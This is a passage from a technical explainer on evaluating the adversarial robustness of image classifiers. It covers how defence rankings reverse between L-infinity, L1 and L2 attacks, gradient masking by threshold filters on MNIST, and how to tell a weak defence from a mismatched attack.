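| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity, 0.06 | L2, 2 | L1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
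| Sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 84% | 99.9% |

The best attack is known in every case, so these are true robust accuracies, and the order still reverses between L-infinity and L2. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can average more than 50% accuracy over the L-infinity and L1 attacks. They caution that the task is much simpler than real data, so the result does not prove that an image classifier faces the same trade-off.

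### The MNIST network that looked robust in L2

Mądry and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and its accuracy was 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack in that norm. In the conference version of their paper, they also ran PGD in L2 and concluded that the network resisted L2 perturbations well, with good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. This seemed plausible because an MNIST image has 784 values, so a corner of the L-infinity ball is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 from its centre in L2.

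Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the released network with a much wider range of methods. The table gives the median L2 distance each attack found and the accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5. An image that the network already misclassifies counts as distance zero, and a failed attack counts as infinite distance.

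| Attack | Information used | AT, median | AT, accuracy | Undefended, median | Undefended, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Gradients | 9.0 | 91% | 1.2 | 18% |
| BIM | Gradients | 4.8 | 88% | 1.1 | 13% |
| BIM, estimated gradients | Scores | 3.4 | 88% | 1.1 | 37% |
| Pointwise Attack | Labels | 1.9 | 71% | 3.4 | 91% |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 1.4 | 37% | 1.2 | 21% |
| Best L2 attack for each image | All | 1.4 | 35% | 1.1 | 8% |

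When measured with BIM, the decision boundary appears more than four times as far away after AT as after ordinary training. The ratio falls to only 1.3 when the best attack is used for each image. Nearly all of this drop comes from Boundary Attack's results on the AT network. Boundary Attack was slightly weaker than BIM on the undefended network, so tests on ordinary networks would not have shown its value against AT.

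The choice of attack also reverses the ranking of AT and Schott and colleagues' defence, analysis by synthesis (ABS). ABS trains a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image. Under BIM with estimated gradients, AT is slightly ahead of ABS, with a median distance of 3.4 against 3.1. ABS is well ahead under Boundary Attack, at 2.6 against 1.4, and under the best attack for each image, at 2.3 against 1.4.

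Schott and colleagues acknowledge that ABS may have an unfair advantage because its structure prevents an attacker from computing gradients. So they wrote an attack for it that moves the image step by step towards the closest version that another digit's generative model can produce. This attack reached a median of 2.7, so it did not overturn the result.

The size of the budget can matter as much as the norm. In L-infinity, AT keeps 88% accuracy at 0.3, the budget it was trained for, compared with 77% for a version of ABS that first rounds every pixel to black or white. But AT's accuracy falls to 50% by 0.34, while the rounded ABS doesn't fall that far until 0.44. Schott and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured their model.

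### How threshold filters mislead PGD

Tramèr and Boneh explain why PGD overstated the L2 robustness of this kind of network. Like Mądry and colleagues, they inspected what an L-infinity-trained MNIST network had learned. They found that its first layer applies threshold filters of the form

$$z=\max\big(0,\;\alpha(x-\epsilon)\big)$$

where x is a pixel value, ε is the training budget and α is a positive constant. Most MNIST pixels are completely black, with a value of 0. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise all of them to 0.3, and every one of these filters still outputs zero.

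An L2 attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. A budget of 1.5 can raise nine black pixels to 0.5, since √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5. All nine pass the threshold, and their filters output 0.2α. This perturbation has less than a fifth of the L2 norm of the L-infinity corner, but it activates filters that the corner cannot.

PGD has trouble finding a perturbation that raises black pixels past 0.3, because the filter's output stays at zero below that threshold. The gradient with respect to a black pixel is then zero, so it doesn't direct PGD to raise the pixel. Random starting points don't help much, because a random perturbation of length 1.5 changes each of the 784 pixels by about 0.05, far below the threshold. Estimating the gradient from scores has the same weakness if the attacker tests small changes.

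Boundary Attack avoids the problem because many pixels have already passed the threshold in the heavily perturbed image from which it starts.

The same filters don't make L-infinity PGD results misleading. No perturbation within the L-infinity budget can activate a filter on a black pixel, so the loss within that budget is smooth, though flat. One network can therefore give a sound result under L-infinity PGD and a badly misleading one under L2 PGD.

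Results from a simpler network support this account. Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on images with pixels rounded to 0 or 1. Its median L-infinity distance was 0.34, the same as AT's and over four times the undefended network's 0.08. Its median L2 distance was 0.9, slightly below the undefended network's 1.1. Thresholding alone can thus provide much of AT's L-infinity robustness on MNIST without improving L2 robustness.

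The explanation depends on most pixels being black, so it applies less well to photographs, whose pixel values spread over the whole range. The CIFAR-10 results for AT in L-infinity show no sign of such a fault, but they do not show whether L2 PGD works on the same networks, so an evaluator should check that separately.

### Training for several norms

To measure the trade-off, Tramèr and Boneh trained separate MNIST networks against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks, with budgets of 0.3, 10 and 2. They tested 1,000 images with gradient attacks, and also used a label-only attack for each norm to detect gradient masking. The last two columns give the accuracy when the attacker can choose the most effective norm for each image, and the average accuracy over the three norms.

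| Training | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Attacker picks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% | 38.2% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 43.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% | 46.7% |
| All three, worst attack per image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% | 63.4% |

L-infinity training leads L2 training by 91 points against L-infinity attacks but trails it by 60 points against L2 attacks. L1 training protects fairly well against L2 attacks, as does L2 training against L1 attacks, but both give almost no protection against L-infinity attacks.

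The ranking of defences can also depend on how the results for different norms are combined. The L-infinity network scores higher than the L2 network if the attacker may pick the norm (6.8% against 0.4%), but lower if the results are averaged over the norms (38.2% against 46.7%). Tramèr and Boneh consider the first measure more natural for security, because an attacker would use whichever perturbation works.

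The network trained against all three kinds of attack does best on both measures, but falls far short of the specialised networks in their own norms. This is partly due to masking, because the network learned the same threshold filters against L-infinity attacks, and these also kept the PGD used in training from exposing its weakness to L1 and L2 attacks.

The L-infinity network had a lower loss under L1 and L2 gradient attacks than the networks trained against those attacks, although it was much less robust in both norms. A low training loss would therefore not have revealed this weakness. Networks trained directly on L1 or L2 still proved robust under label-only attacks. Tramèr and Boneh explain that such training settled on solutions with a higher loss that were much harder to break with stronger attacks.

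On CIFAR-10 they compared L-infinity at 4/255 with L1 at 2000/255, which allows the changes to add up to 7.8:

| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L1 | Attacker picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, worst attack per image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The order reverses here too, though the gaps are less even. The L1-trained network scores about 18 points lower than the L-infinity-trained one under L-infinity attacks, but about 50 points higher under L1 attacks. Someone who saw only the L-infinity results would choose the network that is much weaker overall.

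An attacker could also split the perturbation budget between two norms. This lowered the accuracy of the last network from 61.1% to 58.0%. The small drop suggests that testing the two norms separately covers most of the risk on CIFAR-10. For a linear classifier, Tramèr and Boneh prove that splitting the budget is no more effective than using the better norm alone.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* recommends adding L2 attacks and common corruptions, such as blur and snow, to L-infinity tests. It reports that some defences with high adversarial accuracy do poorly on stricter measures.

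### Prior-OPT on AT and TRADES

More recent label-only tests also include attacks in a different norm from the one used in training. Ma and colleagues tested their Prior-OPT attack on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks defended with AT or TRADES. For ImageNet, the attack's adversarially trained surrogates were ResNet-50s trained in L-infinity at 4/255 or 8/255, or in L2 at a radius of 3.

The strongest version used two surrogates at once, one trained in each norm, and outperformed the other attacks on both datasets. Ma and colleagues draw this conclusion about attacks and do not discuss whether the ranking of AT and TRADES changes between L2 and L-infinity. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret in their design because of both the budget and the surrogates.

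On ImageNet they count an L2 attack as successful if the perturbation is shorter than

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{0.001\,d}$$

For a 224-pixel image, d is 150,528 and the threshold is 12.3, about four times the radius of 3 used in L2 training. A network could therefore resist every perturbation within that radius and still count as broken on every image.

The threshold is also very large in L-infinity terms. It equals the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every value by √0.001 = 0.0316, which is slightly more than 8/255 (0.0314). The L2 budget therefore contains every perturbation available to an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255, as well as many others, such as replacing 50 whole pixels with any colours.

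When an attack has few queries, its success rate at this threshold depends partly on how fast it searches. On an undefended Swin Transformer, the mean L2 distance under Sign-OPT was 20.7 after 5,000 queries, 12.4 after 8,000 and 9.9 after 10,000. An evaluator who stopped at 5,000 would find many adversarial images still outside the threshold, even though the network had no defence.

The choice of surrogate may also bias the comparison. Prior-OPT works best when the surrogate resembles the target, and here both the surrogates and the defended ImageNet targets were ResNet-50s. Surrogates trained with AT probably resemble an AT network more closely than a TRADES one. If so, the attack would find shorter perturbations on AT partly because of that resemblance, and TRADES would look better than it is. A surrogate trained in L2 could similarly help the attack against an L2-trained target.

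### An attack built for another norm

A gradient attack takes a different step in each norm. If the gradient is (3, −1), the most effective L-infinity step of size 1 is (1, −1), because each value may change by the full amount. The most effective L2 step is (0.95, −0.32), which follows the direction of the gradient. In L1 it is (1, 0), because the whole change should go to the value with the largest effect.

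The L1 version takes the correct step but changes only one value at a time, which can be inefficient. Tramèr and Boneh therefore replaced it with an attack that changes a chosen share of the values, those with the largest gradients. Without this change, a model could have seemed robust in an L1 test only because the attack progressed slowly.

An example with two values shows how much a mismatch can matter. Suppose the boundary lies where 3δ₁ + δ₂ = 1.2:

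| Attack designed for | Perturbation | L2 size | L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.36, 0.12) | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| L-infinity | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Each search finds the smallest perturbation in its own norm. At an L-infinity budget of 0.32, an evaluator who used the L2 attack would still count this image as robust, although an adversarial example exists at an L-infinity distance of 0.30. An evaluator who used the L-infinity attack at an L2 budget of 0.40 would also wrongly count the image as robust.

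Measuring an attack in a different norm from the one it minimises overstates the distance to the boundary. This error grows with the number of input values, mainly when an L2 attack is measured in L-infinity. For example, suppose a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions has normally distributed weights. The closest point in L2 changes each value in proportion to its weight, and the largest weight is about 3.7 times the standard deviation, so the L-infinity size of the change is about three times the true L-infinity distance. The closest point in L-infinity is only about 1.25 times as far away in L2 as the true L2 distance.

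This may explain part of Sign-OPT's fivefold gap to RayS on AT, although with a threefold penalty, slow search or a curved boundary would have to account for the rest. Prior-OPT could have a similar penalty because, according to its published listing, it steps along its estimated gradient in both norms and uses the chosen norm to measure the distance reached.

### Telling a weak defence from a mismatched attack

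When two networks change places between norms, the leader's score in the new norm is the one to doubt. The lower score rests on actual adversarial examples, which count whatever norm the attack was designed for. An evaluator can test the leader's score as follows:

1. Attack the leader with methods designed for the new norm, including at least one that uses gradients and one that uses only labels.
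2. For each image, keep the smallest perturbation that any attack found, measured in that norm.
3. Run the same attacks on an undefended network that a white-box attack can break on every image. An attack that fails there is too weak to support a ranking.
4. Give the network that was behind the same treatment, and compare the two again.

If the leading defence falls behind under a different attack, the original attack caused the reversal in ranking. If it stays ahead under several unrelated attacks, the other defence is probably weaker in that norm.

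The two MNIST leads in L2 have different causes. AT led ABS under BIM with estimated gradients, but Boundary Attack cut AT's median distance from 3.4 to 1.4 and put it behind ABS, so its earlier lead came from the choice of attack. L2 training leads L-infinity training by 71.8% to 11.3% after gradient and label-only attacks on both networks, so that difference comes from the defences.

A third MNIST result, which suggests that AT made the network more fragile, remains open. Schott and colleagues also counted how many pixels an attacker has to change, a measure known as L0, and found a median of 4 for AT and 9 for the undefended network. The 4 proves that AT is weak in L0. But the 9 comes almost entirely from the Pointwise Attack, which adds black and white specks until the label changes and then restores as many pixels as it can. A better L0 attack might bring the undefended network's median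 down to 4 or below.

A high enough proven lower bound on the leading defence's distance would settle such a case without further attacks. Schott and colleagues proved that the mean L2 distance of ABS is at least 0.69. AT's median distance under attack is 1.4, so the bound is too low to prove that ABS is more robust, even though the results of every strong attack suggest that it is.

AT and TRADES are a different kind of pair, because evaluators usually compare versions trained for the same norm and budget. L2 tests then take both networks outside their training conditions, and the geometry gives no reason to expect a larger effect on one than on the other. Their reversal under HSJA doesn't predict the L2 result either, because it happened within L-infinity. An L2 comparison would need attacks of the same quality in L2, and any surrogates would have to resemble both networks equally.
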